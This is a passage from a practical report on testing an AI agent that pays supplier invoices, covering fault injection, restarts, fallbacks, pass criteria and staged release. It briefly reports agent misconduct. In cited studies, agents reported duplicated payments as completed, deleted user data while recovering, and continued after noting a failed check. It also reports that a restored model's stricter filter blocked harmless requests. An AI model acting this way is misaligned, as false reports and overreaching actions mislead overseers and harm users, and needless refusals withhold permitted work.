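### The fault-injection study of November 2026

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested what each of these safeguards contributes, using a small agent system whose tool calls could add an alert to a list, create or update a support ticket, or move a case to its next status. Xu wrote 24 test cases, collected 96 responses to them from two language models, and replayed the same responses in every trial so that the models couldn't cause any difference between the set-ups.

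Xu injected ten types of fault:

- an invalid or outdated authorisation;
- a crash after the system had logged the action, a crash just before the effect, and a crash just after it;
- a lost or delayed reply;
- a failure to save the evidence of an action, and a failure to complete its log entry;
- a pause or forced stop;
- a repeated delivery of the same request;
- tampering with the saved evidence.

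There were 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. A separate database recorded every effect in the target system, so an error in the agent system's own log couldn't hide a duplicate.

The full set-up checked authorisation, kept an intent log, used idempotency keys that the target respected, reconciled after a crash and sealed its evidence against tampering. Xu compared it with three simpler set-ups without an intent log or protection against repeats, and with versions of the full set-up that lacked one group of safeguards. The counts were the same on both platforms.

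| Comparison | What Xu counted | Full set-up | Comparison set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each simpler set-up | Repeated effects after a crash or repeated delivery | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 |
| No intent log or related controls | Effects with no final entry in the system's records | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 |
| No intent log or related controls | Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 |
| No reconciliation | Crashes after an effect whose outcome stayed ambiguous | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

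The last row is the most useful for a firm. Without reconciliation, the system never repeated an effect, because the keys still worked. But in all 100 known crashes after an effect, it couldn't determine whether the action had happened. At the invoice firm, no supplier would be paid twice, but someone would have to check a growing number of invoices to find out which had been paid.

The figure of 117 depends on the mix of actions in the test. Xu couldn't verify that the lost and delayed replies in the original trials had occurred, so a further experiment repeated the trials with better records. The simpler set-ups duplicated every alert and ticket update, but never a change of case status, because the target accepted that change only from the expected earlier status. This gave 66 repeated effects in 100 trials, against none for the full set-up. A firm can easily copy this protection wherever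 a record has a status. For example, the payment system could refuse to create a second payment for an invoice.

The full set-up ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest one, completing 3 actions a second instead of about 20 on Windows, the slower platform. This would hardly affect the invoice agent, which makes only 12 changes a minute, or 0.2 a second. Reduced availability is a more serious problem. When Xu prevented the system from saving evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it wouldn't mark an action as complete without evidence. This is probably the right choice for payments, but a full disk could then hold up the whole payment run, so a full disk should trigger its own alert.

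The study is a preprint by one author, and nobody has peer reviewed it. Xu has submitted a later version, with more authors, to a journal. The thousands of trials reuse 24 constructed cases, so they are much weaker evidence than thousands of different cases would be. Xu's team built the target system, which handled the keys perfectly, and ran everything on a single machine. The simpler set-ups had no means of recovery, so some of their failures are unsurprising. The version without an intent log lacked four controls at once, so we can't tell from the results which of them matters most. The data and code aren't public. I'm not surprised by the direction of the results, since databases have relied on the same methods for decades, but the exact counts are weak evidence of how a real bank connection would behave.

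### Whether the agent can settle its own actions

An agent that restarts with its notes intact could in principle reconcile the unfinished actions itself. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied how agents recover without special help, using recorded runs from AppWorld. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and agents write short programs to do tasks in them, such as shopping and sending messages. Some programs failed after making only part of their changes, and the agent then wrote a new version and carried on.

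Trofimov and Novikov sampled 200 of these cases and confirmed from the databases that 145 had left partial changes. They estimate that 24.6% of such recoveries (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%) left harm behind. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an effect. The others deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, and an idempotency key can't reliably prevent those. Most of the cases involved older or smaller models and a shopping app, so the rate may not apply to a current model in an accounts department.

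Agents also don't reliably reuse the same key when they repeat an operation. In a pilot with 17 of these cases and one small model, the agent had to supply an identifier for each operation and often gave a repeated operation a new one. Stronger models did much better in Li's experiment, but the few that changed the key when they resent a late request caused a duplicate each time. The harness should therefore create the key and attach it to every attempt.

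A key built from the content of the request can block legitimate work. In the AppWorld cases, such a key would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, but it would also have matched changes that the task required in 30 cases. A key made from the supplier, the amount and the date would block the second of two genuine €2,000 invoices from one supplier on the same day. A better key combines the supplier's number with the invoice number, and adds an instalment number if the firm pays in parts.

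The agent's final report cannot replace reconciliation either. In Li's runs, agents that had duplicated an effect reported the task as completed 90% of the time.

### Testing a restart

A stop drill ends once the connected systems show no further effects. A restart test continues from there and checks whether the unfinished work ends up correct. It can use the same test copies and fault injector as the drill.

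Testers should end the harness's process abruptly, since an orderly shutdown may give it time to complete its log. The timing of the interruption matters most. For call 10, which releases the payment, four moments cover the main cases.

| Moment of interruption | Correct result after the restart | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| After the intent log entry, before the request leaves | The harness finds no payment and sends one | The order is marked as paid without a payment |
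| After the payment takes effect, before the reply arrives | The harness finds the payment and completes the log entry | A second payment |
| After the reply arrives, before the log entry is complete | The same | The entry stays open and nobody gets an alert |
| While the request is delayed, so that it takes effect after the first check | The payment stays unknown and goes to a clerk, or the harness resends it with the same key | A second payment under a new key |

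After each interruption, testers save a copy of every database, restart the harness and let it finish. They then compare the intent log, the payment system's list and the test bank's list. The test passes if all three show the same single payment, or if the log correctly marks the payment as unknown and the case has been passed to a named person. Testers should wait until the delayed request has arrived before they compare, or they will miss the duplicate.

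The agent makes six changes per invoice, so testing each at four moments takes 24 cases. The harness and the log are ordinary software, and testers can replay recorded model responses, as Xu did, so repeating the cases after every update takes few resources. Testers should also run some cases with the live model, because it may respond to a restart by starting the invoice over.

Two longer tests are worth adding. In the first, testers wait until the idempotency key has expired before restarting the agent. The harness should look up the payment instead of relying on the key. In the second, testers recreate the eight payments (five executed, two queued and one unknown) and ask a clerk who hasn't seen the answer to settle them from the records.

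*RetryBench* (2026), a small test suite for how models handle retries, recommends reporting separately whether the agent was allowed to retry, which effects occurred, and whether it completed the recovery. A single pass rate would not distinguish an agent that pays an invoice twice from one that safely leaves it unfinished.

### Emails and other effects that can't be reversed

Most mail systems offer neither an idempotency key nor a way to recall a message. If the harness crashes while sending a payment notice at call 12, staff can check the mail server's log for the message. The sent folder may lag, as it did by two minutes in Li's simulated mail service.

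When the records don't show whether a message was sent, the firm has to choose the less harmful mistake: sending it twice or not at all. A supplier that misses a payment notice will still see the money in its account, so the agent shouldn't resend the notice. The agent should resend a warning that a product is dangerous, because a second copy does almost no harm and a missing one could lead to an injury. The firm can record this choice in the action register for each type of message, so that nobody has to make it during an incident.

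A false email is worse than a duplicate. If the agent wrongly treats payment 8 as paid and notifies the supplier, the supplier may ship the next order before the firm's correction arrives. Trofimov and Novikov include this problem in their catalogue of tool failures, using the example of a supplier who acts on an offer that the sender later withdraws. No compensating action by the sender can reverse what the supplier has done, so the only protection is to control when the message goes out.

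For the invoice agent, this means holding the notice until the bank confirms the payment. The harness can place the notice in an outbox that releases it only when the payment's reference has the status "executed". Restart tests should check that, after an interruption during call 10, the outbox contains one unsent notice for payment 8 and keeps it while the payment's outcome is unknown.

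## Testing the fallback process

Even after staff have settled the unfinished payments, another 400 invoices arrive the next morning. If the agent still isn't running, a fallback process has to handle them until it is.

The invoice firm has five main options. It could put another model in the same harness, or use fixed rules to pay the invoices that match their orders exactly. It could run a reduced service, in which the agent still reads invoices and prepares payments but a clerk releases them. It could also queue the invoices until the agent is back in service, or have clerks process them by hand.

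### What each fallback survives

The right choice depends on why the agent isn't running. The firm may have stopped it for making mistakes, a connected system may have failed, or the provider may have withdrawn the model.

| Fallback | The firm stops the agent | A connected system fails | The provider withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | Works only if the old model caused the mistakes | Fails too | Works if the firm has tested it and can still reach it |
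| Fixed rules | Work for simple invoices if the data is sound | Fail if they need that system | Work for simple invoices |
| Reduced service | Works if clerks can spot the mistakes | Works for steps that don't need that system | Fails, because it needs the model |
| Queue | Works until payments fall due | Works until payments fall due | Works until payments fall due |
| Staff | Work, but more slowly | Work if they can get the information elsewhere | Work, but more slowly |

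In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises firms to find alternative models so that they don't depend on a single one. This helps if a provider withdraws a model, but not if the problem lies in the firm's data. In the earlier case of the outdated bank details, a second model, a fixed rule or a clerk using only the same old copy of the supplier records would pay the same accounts. Until someone corrects the records, the firm should leave the affected invoices in the queue or have a clerk phone each supplier.

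Shared credentials cause a similar problem. If staff stopped the agent by blocking its payments login, a second model that uses the same login can't pay anyone either. If they unblock the login, the old agent may start making payments again.

A good fallback therefore shares as little as possible with the agent. AWS groups its data centres into separate zones for this reason, and each zone runs independent copies of its main services. It also avoids updating several zones at once, because any change can cause a failure. The invoice firm can list everything the agent depends on, from the model to the logins, and mark which of these each fallback also uses.

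Bain recommends that an agent switch to simpler rules, or hand over to a person, when its confidence falls. This works for a blurred scan, but in the case of the outdated bank details, nothing in the agent's context would lower its confidence, so staff need to be able to start the fallback themselves.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later under a US government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also reported the shutdown.

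Willison (2026) recorded when this happened, using a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. It received a reply at 9:58 p.m. and an error at 9:59, about four and a half hours after the order. In most of the euro area it was almost four on Saturday morning, so the invoice firm would have had the weekend to prepare. The same order on a Tuesday morning could have interrupted a payment run.

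The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Customers who used the model through AWS, Google or Microsoft waited longer. A firm that depended on Fable 5 went without it for at least 12 working days.

Switching models would have solved the problem in this case. Anthropic's other models kept working, and the company recommended one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, in the error message. But a second model from the same company wouldn't help if an order or outage affected all of its models. Several bills in Congress would also let the government order shutdowns, so a firm should have at least one fallback that doesn't depend on its usual provider.

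A firm can switch quickly to a second model only if it has already tested that model on its own invoices, because changing models can break a working agent.

Switching back to the original model also needs testing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the restored version had a stricter safety filter that blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so an agent could use two models in the same run.

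A temporary switch can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Cosmic, a web software company, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that agents it had automatically moved to Opus 4.8 stayed there unless customers switched them back. This may be the safer default, but the firm should know which model its invoice agent is using.

### What US banks are preparing

Reuters reported in autumn 2026 that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their own agents. In the version Hindustan Times published, four sources describe banks reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had created. One source added that banks are testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt this work.

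The sources are anonymous, and the story doesn't name the banks running these tests or give any results. The part about backup processes also comes from only one person, so it is weak evidence of how common such tests are.

The examples show why a bank needs more than one kind of fallback. A loan application can usually wait in a queue for a day. Fraud detection can't wait if payments continue, because criminals could send money without any checks. The bank needs rules or staff that can take over immediately, or it has to hold the payments as well.

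### Why rarely used fallbacks fail

A fallback can make a failure worse. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, the engineer Jacob Gabrielson describes an outage at Amazon around 2001. The retail website displayed shipping speeds from a supply-chain database that couldn't handle all the traffic, so Amazon put a cache, a store of recent answers, on each web server. If a cache failed, its server queried the database directly.

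Amazon's website servers had a fallback of querying the database directly when their caches failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database at once and it locked up, which took down the whole website. Amazon's fulfilment centres needed the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have prevented customers from seeing shipping speeds.

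Gabrielson argues that such failures are hard to catch in advance. Engineers can simulate one broken component, but recreating a real emergency, when several things fail together, is much harder. A bug in the fallback can stay hidden for years, and by the time it matters, the people who wrote the code may have forgotten how it works. He also asks why a company would switch to a worse method when something is already going wrong.

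Amazon generally prefers making its main systems more reliable to building fallbacks. Where a service needs an alternative, AWS recommends running it continuously alongside the main system. For example, the service might get an answer from each and randomly choose which one to use. Engineers can then find faults in the alternative during normal operation.

The invoice firm's fallback could overload its clerks, as happened to the database in the 2001 outage. In the fault tests, handing an invoice to a clerk was often the right response. But if the supplier records fail at 9:00, the agent hands over 120 invoices an hour. Suppose the clerks can process 200 in an eight-hour day, or 25 an hour. By 11:00 they have 190 invoices waiting, and they can't open the supplier records either. The agent should therefore pause after a set number of handovers and leave the remaining invoices in the mailbox.

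Amazon's argument is weaker for an accounts department than for a website, because most invoices can wait a day while a web page has to load almost immediately. Gabrielson accepts that some fallbacks are necessary, such as writing flight information on whiteboards when an airport's display boards fail. The firm also has a good answer to his question about switching to a worse method. Clerks are slower than the agent, but suppliers still need to be paid.

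His remedy works well here too. The firm could give clerks 20 randomly chosen invoices a day, which would take a tenth of their capacity and reveal an expired login within days. It shouldn't let a clerk and the agent both pay the same invoice. But the agent can prepare a payment for each of the clerks' invoices without releasing it, and the firm can compare it with the clerk's.

The firm could send another 20 invoices a day to its second model. After 15 working days, that model would have handled 300, about the number needed to catch a fault that affects 1 in 100 invoices. A random selection may contain few difficult cases, so the firm should add some, such as part deliveries and changes of bank details.

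### Whether staff can still do the work

The most relevant evidence comes from accountants at a Finnish IT services company. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company used software to automate its fixed-asset accounting for over a decade. In 2015 the company decided to switch to a more general system that left much of this work to the accountants.

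One accountant had lost some of the necessary skills, and another had never had them because she hadn't done this work before the software arrived. The old software had also allocated certain depreciation differences, which the accountants didn't know was necessary. One accountant said they noticed only after a year that nobody was doing it.

The accountants recovered by studying the regulations, taking courses and copying the old software's tax form into a spreadsheet. They also compared their calculations with old records, wrote manuals and bought advice from the software's maker. These steps are sensible, but a firm can't complete them during a three-day stop.

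The main findings come from three employees of one company, so they don't show how often this happens. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later study, suggests that workers and managers may both fail to notice the loss of skills. Asking clerks whether they could still process invoices by hand is therefore a poor substitute for having them do it.

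Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments in which 1,222 people did mathematics and reading tasks. Their performance dropped sharply when they lost access to an AI assistant. However, they had used it for only about ten minutes, and Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI performs, what remains?* that motivation may explain part of the drop.

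The review by Riva and colleagues also covers customer-support staff who kept some of their productivity gains when their AI assistant went down. In a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, AI improved juniors' drafts more than seniors'. On a later task without AI, seniors kept most of the advantage, while juniors showed no average gain.

The best-known study of lost skills is about doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients examined before and after the introduction of AI differed in ways that affect detection, and that the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly.

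Most of the research that Riva and colleagues reviewed covers minutes to weeks, so the firm can't use it to predict how well its clerks will work after two years with the agent. Clerks hired after the firm introduced the agent are probably the greater concern, because they have to learn the process for the first time, while an experienced clerk may need a day to remember it.

### How long the backlog lasts

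If clerks can process 200 of the day's 400 invoices, the backlog grows by 200 a day. After a three-day stop, 600 invoices worth €1.2 million are waiting. When the agent restarts, it has to process new invoices as well as old ones. If it can handle 500 a day, the backlog shrinks by 100 a day and takes six working days to clear.

In general,

days to clear = days stopped × (arrivals − staff capacity) / (agent capacity − arrivals),

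which here is 3 × (400 − 200) / (500 − 400) = 6.

The time needed to clear the backlog depends heavily on the agent's spare capacity. If the agent could handle only 420 invoices a day, it would take 30 days. At its usual two payments a minute, the agent needs 250 minutes for 500 invoices, but the login window in the action register, from 9:00 to 13:00, is ten minutes shorter. Unless someone extends the window, the agent can process only 480 invoices a day and needs seven and a half days to clear the backlog.

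Keeping the clerks on the invoices after the restart is safer than running the agent all day, which would give a newly repaired agent more time to make mistakes. Together, the clerks and the agent can process 700 invoices a day and clear the backlog in two days.

The formula also shows why staff alone are a poor fallback for a withdrawn model. If the firm had relied only on its clerks for the 12 working days without Fable 5, 2,400 invoices would have been waiting at the end. The agent would have needed another 24 working days to clear them.

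The order of work matters too. Suppose 40 of each day's invoices are urgent because the supplier will charge a fee or hold back a delivery if they are delayed. Each working day of delay costs €100 for an urgent invoice and €1 for any other. The table covers the three-day stop and the six-day recovery. The clerks return to their usual work after the restart.

| Order of work | Invoices delayed | Longest delay | Cost |
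|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest first | 2,400 | 2 days | €29,430 |
| Newest first | 600 | 8 days | €29,430 |
| Urgent first, then oldest | 2,240 | 2 days | €2,700 |

The total delay is 2,700 invoice-days in every row because the same number of invoices gets processed each day. Processing urgent invoices first, so that only ordinary invoices are delayed, cuts the cost by about 91%. This works as long as no more than 200 urgent invoices arrive per day of the stop.

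Clerks can easily start working through the newest invoices first by accident, since many mail programs show the latest message at the top. This order delays fewer invoices, but some from the first day wait eight working days. To put urgent invoices first, clerks need a list of due dates and held deliveries that they can open without the agent.

Fixed rules could prevent the backlog entirely. If the rules can pay 200 exact matches a day, the clerks have only the other 200 to process. Those will be the difficult ones, though, so the clerks may process fewer than usual.

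### Switching the agent off for a working day

The clerks' capacity of 200 invoices a day is an estimate until the firm tests it. The best test is to switch off the live agent for an ordinary working day and have the staff do its work. The firm should warn the treasurer and the bank, and name someone who can end the exercise early if an urgent payment is at risk.

Testers should stop the agent partway through its run, say at 9:05, after it has sent ten payments. This leaves some work half finished, as a real stop would. They should try to include an invoice that the agent has recorded but not paid, a payment it has created but not released, and a supplier it has asked for a missing order number. For each case, the clerk needs to know what the agent has completed, what is still uncertain and whether anyone is waiting for a reply. If the clerk can find this information only in the agent's own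 log, the handover needs to be improved.

During the day, an observer should record:

- how long it takes before a clerk completes the first invoice;
- how many invoices the clerks finish each hour;
- how long urgent and ordinary invoices wait;
- how many payments have the wrong amount or account, or are duplicates;
- each time a clerk needs a login, a rule or a colleague who isn't available.

A second person should check the clerks' work and compare it with the agent's on a normal day. Even if the clerks process 200 invoices without an error, their true error rate could still be about 1.5%, so a one-day test measures their speed more reliably than their accuracy.

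If the clerks finish 200 invoices, 190 will be waiting at the end of the day. The agent can clear them in two days, but the firm has to be careful when it hands the work back. The emails the clerks dealt with are still in the mailbox, so the agent may open them again. At call 6, the agent searches for earlier payments and will find any that the clerks sent through the payment system. But if a clerk used the bank's website, the search won't find that payment, and the agent may pay the supplier again.

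To avoid this, each invoice should have a status showing whether it is assigned to the agent, assigned to a clerk or finished. At a fixed time the clerks stop taking new invoices, complete the ones they have started and enter any payments made elsewhere. Staff then reconcile the records and give the agent only the invoices that nobody has started. Testers can first rehearse this on the test copies, leaving five paid invoices in the mailbox to see whether the agent pays them again.

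The firm needs separate exercises for the other two triggers. To simulate a withdrawn model, testers can make every call to it return an error like the one Willison received, then run the second model on the test copies. To simulate a failed system, they can block the clerks' access to the purchasing records for an hour. A list of open orders, exported each morning, would let the clerks keep working. They shouldn't take bank details from this list, because it may be out of date.

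### Signs that a fallback exists only on paper

Some weaknesses are visible before any exercise:

- The plan is to "return to manual processing", but nobody knows how many invoices a day that means.
- The plan counts people who have left. If only three of five clerks remain and all work at the same speed, they can process 120 invoices a day, and a three-day stop leaves 840 waiting.
- The clerks no longer have permission to release payments. Removing it may have been good security, but someone has to be able to restore it within minutes.
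- The instructions are in a system that would be down in the same emergency.
- The second model has never processed one of the firm's invoices, or its account has a usage limit too low for 400 a day.
- Nobody has a current list of the processes that depend on each model. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security recommends such an inventory in ITPro, and without one a firm may learn of a dependency only when the process stops.
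- Some of the firm's payment rules exist only in the agent's prompt. A clerk who has never seen the rule to hold a certain supplier's invoices until an inspection will pay them on time, and the mistake may not come to light until the goods turn out to be faulty.

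## Deciding whether the tests are enough to go live

Someone has to decide whether the agent may pay real suppliers, based on the results of fault tests, stop drills, restart tests and a day without the agent. The firm should set the pass marks before it sees any results, and it needs to know how much evidence a series of clean tests provides.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the agent mishandles a lost payment confirmation with probability p each time. The chance that n independent tests all go well is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the firm needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5%:

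(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 5%, n is 58.4, so the firm needs 59 tests without a failure. For 1%, it needs 299. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer. An agent that fails 5% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 59 tests.

If the firm wants to allow one failure, it needs 93 tests instead of 59, or 473 instead of 299. It has to choose the number of tests in advance. If it plans 59 tests and extends them to 93 only after a failure, an agent that fails 5% of the time has about a 7.5% chance of passing. Changing the agent's instructions and starting again until all 59 tests succeed is worse. If the changes leave the failure rate at 5%, the agent has a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

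Whether 299 tests are enough depends on how often the tested situation comes up. A 1% failure rate on ordinary invoices means four wrong payments a day, which is too many. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 29,956 invoices, or 75 working days' worth, so the firm has to rely on limits and checks outside the agent for errors that rare. A situation that rarely comes up needs fewer tests. If the bank loses one confirmation in 1,000 and the agent mishandles fewer than 5% of those cases, fewer than 1 payment in 20,000 goes wrong this way, or less than one every 50 working days.

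### Why repeating a few cases proves less

Testers could also reach 300 runs by processing 20 invoices 15 times each. But suppose the agent always fails on the 5% of invoices that include a credit note. There is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that 20 randomly chosen invoices include no credit note, in which case the agent would pass all 300 runs even though it gets 20 invoices wrong every day.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI framework for deciding whether an agent is fit for use, therefore counts repeated runs of one case as a single case. It does the same for related cases, such as several from one customer. If 299 invoices come from 30 suppliers and the agent's mistakes depend on each supplier's layout, the test may provide little more evidence than 30 separate cases would. The November 2026 study of recovery after faults had this weakness because it reused the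 same 24 cases.

The calculation also assumes that testers draw the invoices at random from those the agent will receive. Hand-picked awkward cases help testers find faults, but testers can't use them to estimate the failure rate.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that is right in 90% of runs gets eight runs in a row right only 43% of the time (0.9^8), if its mistakes are random. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test ten versions of some code and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit a firm sending payments, because every attempt sends money.

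To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five runs, there are ten ways to choose three runs, and four of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 40%.

In the original experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run and about 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been only about 2% (0.61^8), so the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. Those scores are more than two years old, and later work found errors in the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 had faults such as wrong answer keys. When an agent fails a test, a firm should first check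 that its own answer key is correct.

Current evaluations still use pass^k, usually with three attempts and alongside the average success rate. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks that change records in simulated products, such as booking a meeting room. The best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.8% of runs on average, but no model succeeded in all three runs on 60% or more of the tasks. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the τ-bench approach to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the single-run success rate, so a capable but erratic agent gets a low score.

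The invoice agent processes each invoice once, so the single-run rate can be used to predict how many invoices go wrong each day. Like outcome consistency, pass^k helps show whether the same invoices keep failing. It also describes how likely a supplier is to have a series of invoices processed without a mistake. If a supplier sends one invoice a month and the agent gets 99% of invoices right, with errors occurring at random, the chance of a year without a mistake is 88.6%.

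### Pass criteria for the invoice agent

An agent can have a high average score even if it never holds an invoice. If 20 of the day's 400 invoices should be held, an agent that pays all of them is right 95% of the time.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of decision with 13 models on statistical work for industry. An early check, such as whether a measuring device was accurate enough, determined whether the next analysis was valid. The benchmark used matching tasks in which the check passed or failed at the same point. The models correctly continued 92% of the time when the check passed, but correctly stopped or changed course only 19% of the time when it failed. They often continued even after correctly reporting the failure. The scoring was strict, because running a forbidden analysis counted as an error even if the model left it out of its report. Experts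 who read a sample of the reports estimated that the agents acted on invalid evidence in 47% of such decisions.

Telling the models that stopping was acceptable helped some of them. One model's correct decisions to stop rose from 23% to 79%, but its correct decisions to continue fell from 82% to 67%. So if the firm gives the invoice agent such an instruction, it should test the agent on invoices that should be paid as well as those that should be held.

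Suppose the firm sets six criteria and gets these results:

| Criterion | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the stop order to the last effect | At most 5 minutes in each of 59 drills | 4 minutes at most |
| Exposure in an unannounced fault | At most 25 payments (€50,000) | 42 payments (€84,000) |
| Duplicate payments after a restart | None in 299 tests with different invoices | 2 |
| Unresolved payments after a stop | All listed within 30 minutes, each with a named person | All listed within 20 minutes |
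| Invoices the agent should hold | None paid out of 59 | None paid |
| Urgent invoices on a day without the agent | All 40 paid on time | All 40 paid |

The treasurer should set the exposure limit based on how much the firm could afford to lose. When the firm tests the fallback for the last criterion, it must use only the clerks who will still handle invoices after the launch. The whole department is still there before the launch, and including everyone in the test would make the fallback look better than it is.

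The agent isn't ready to go live because it met only four of the six pass marks. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

### Repairing, narrowing permissions or postponing

The right response depends on whether the firm knows why a test failed. Suppose both duplicate payments happened because the harness created a new idempotency key when it restarted. That is an ordinary software bug, and the firm should repair it. The firm can rerun the same invoices to confirm the repair, but it needs 299 new ones to show that the failure rate is now below 1%. The original two failures in 299 tests are compatible with a rate of up to 2.1%, and the developers may have fixed only the two cases they saw.

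Narrowing the agent's permissions is a quicker way to reduce exposure. The agent sent 34 of the 42 payments in 17 minutes, and the other 8 came from the queue. If the payment system limits the agent to one payment a minute, the total falls to 25, which meets the pass mark. The agent can then make only 240 payments between 9:00 and 13:00, which leaves 160 invoices a day for the clerks. Alternatively, the firm could keep the usual speed, freeze the queue during a stop, and cut the time staff take to notice a fault from 10 minutes to 5.5.

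If clerks take 160 invoices, they should get the ones the agent is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the agent gets 98% of all invoices right and the clerks get 99%. If the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, it might be right on 99.6% of the 240 invoices it keeps, and together they would get about 2.6 invoices a day wrong. If its confidence is no guide, they would get 6.4 wrong.

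Chatrath and colleagues found that two models with nearly the same accuracy at auditing medical records needed different amounts of human review. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The researchers chose each model's confidence threshold using 375 cases and tested it on another 375. They required the lower end of the success rate's confidence range, not just the observed rate, to reach 76%. They also assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but a firm should measure its own reviewers' accuracy.

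*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets a limit on the error rate among answers that go out without review. That would suit the invoice firm, because the clerks' accuracy could offset the agent's errors in an overall rate.

Postponing the launch is right if nobody can explain a failure or if the fallback doesn't work. A delay is easy to manage while the people who used to do the work are still there, so the firm shouldn't give them other jobs until the agent has completed its trial.

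### Releasing the agent in stages

Even an agent that passes everything should start with a small part of the work. A reasonable plan for the invoice agent is:

| Stage | Invoices | What the agent can change | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 1,000 past invoices | Only test copies | All pass marks met |
| Alongside staff | All 400 a day for 20 working days | Only test copies | Someone has explained every difference from the clerks' work |
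| Small live share | 20 a day, chosen at random, for 15 working days | Live records and payments | No wrong payment |
| Wider use | 100, then 200, then 400 a day | Live records and payments | Two weeks at each level without a rollback |

The replay must leave out any invoices the developers used to write the agent's instructions. Running the agent alongside staff also tests it on this month's invoices, including the month-end rush, but doesn't show what happens when a real bank responds slowly. When the agent and a clerk disagree, someone else has to find out which was right, because it may be the agent.

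The small live share puts about €40,000 a day at risk and produces 300 cases in 15 days, but it reveals problems slowly. If the agent gets 1% of invoices wrong, only 18% of days will contain an error. Going straight from 20 invoices a day to 400 after a good first week would therefore be premature.

During wider use, software should automatically return the work to clerks, or to the previous version of the agent, as soon as the agent exceeds a preset limit. The limit could be one confirmed duplicate payment.

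The software that triggers the rollback can also fail. Qin and colleagues describe a trial release in which the program measuring its success crashes because of an unexpected date format. The records then show a failed release while the new version keeps running. In their design, the system prepares the rollback before switching to the new version, and every trial has a deadline. A crash in the monitoring also triggers the rollback. The invoice firm can copy this by sending invoices to clerks whenever the monitoring stops reporting.

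Bilal and colleagues propose specifying, for each level of authority, which tools an agent may use, what evidence it needs first, and its limits, rollback and audit duties. The plan above is a short version of that for one agent.

### The August 2026 readiness checklist

Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, offer a general checklist for firms that want to use agents in core processes. Its ten items cover:

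- before deployment, recording every step the agent takes, studying likely failures, setting acceptance criteria, testing the whole process in a realistic environment, and arranging human oversight and rollback;
- in early use, monitoring the steps, collecting users' reports and correcting failed tasks;
- in the long run, storing lessons for the agent to reuse and reporting how thorough the tests were.

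The checklist is a good basis for testing an agent's ordinary work. It includes setting criteria based on many runs instead of one, and checking database changes as well as the final answer. But it doesn't specify how many tests to run, and Huo and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough.

The list covers emergencies least thoroughly. Its item on oversight and rollback explains only which decisions people should review, so a firm could tick it without knowing how to undo anything. The list also has no timed stop test, no fallback process and nothing on which changes require new tests.

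Two of the checklist's recommendations could also cause harm in accounts payable. When a task fails, the checklist advises trying a recovery, such as having the agent reflect and retry, before rolling back or escalating. If the failed task was releasing a payment, the harness must first check whether the money went out. The checklist also recommends updating the agent's instructions or memory with lessons from past runs and checking that the agent improves on similar tasks. Each update can break something that worked before, so the firm should also repeat its failure tests.

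### Changes that require new tests

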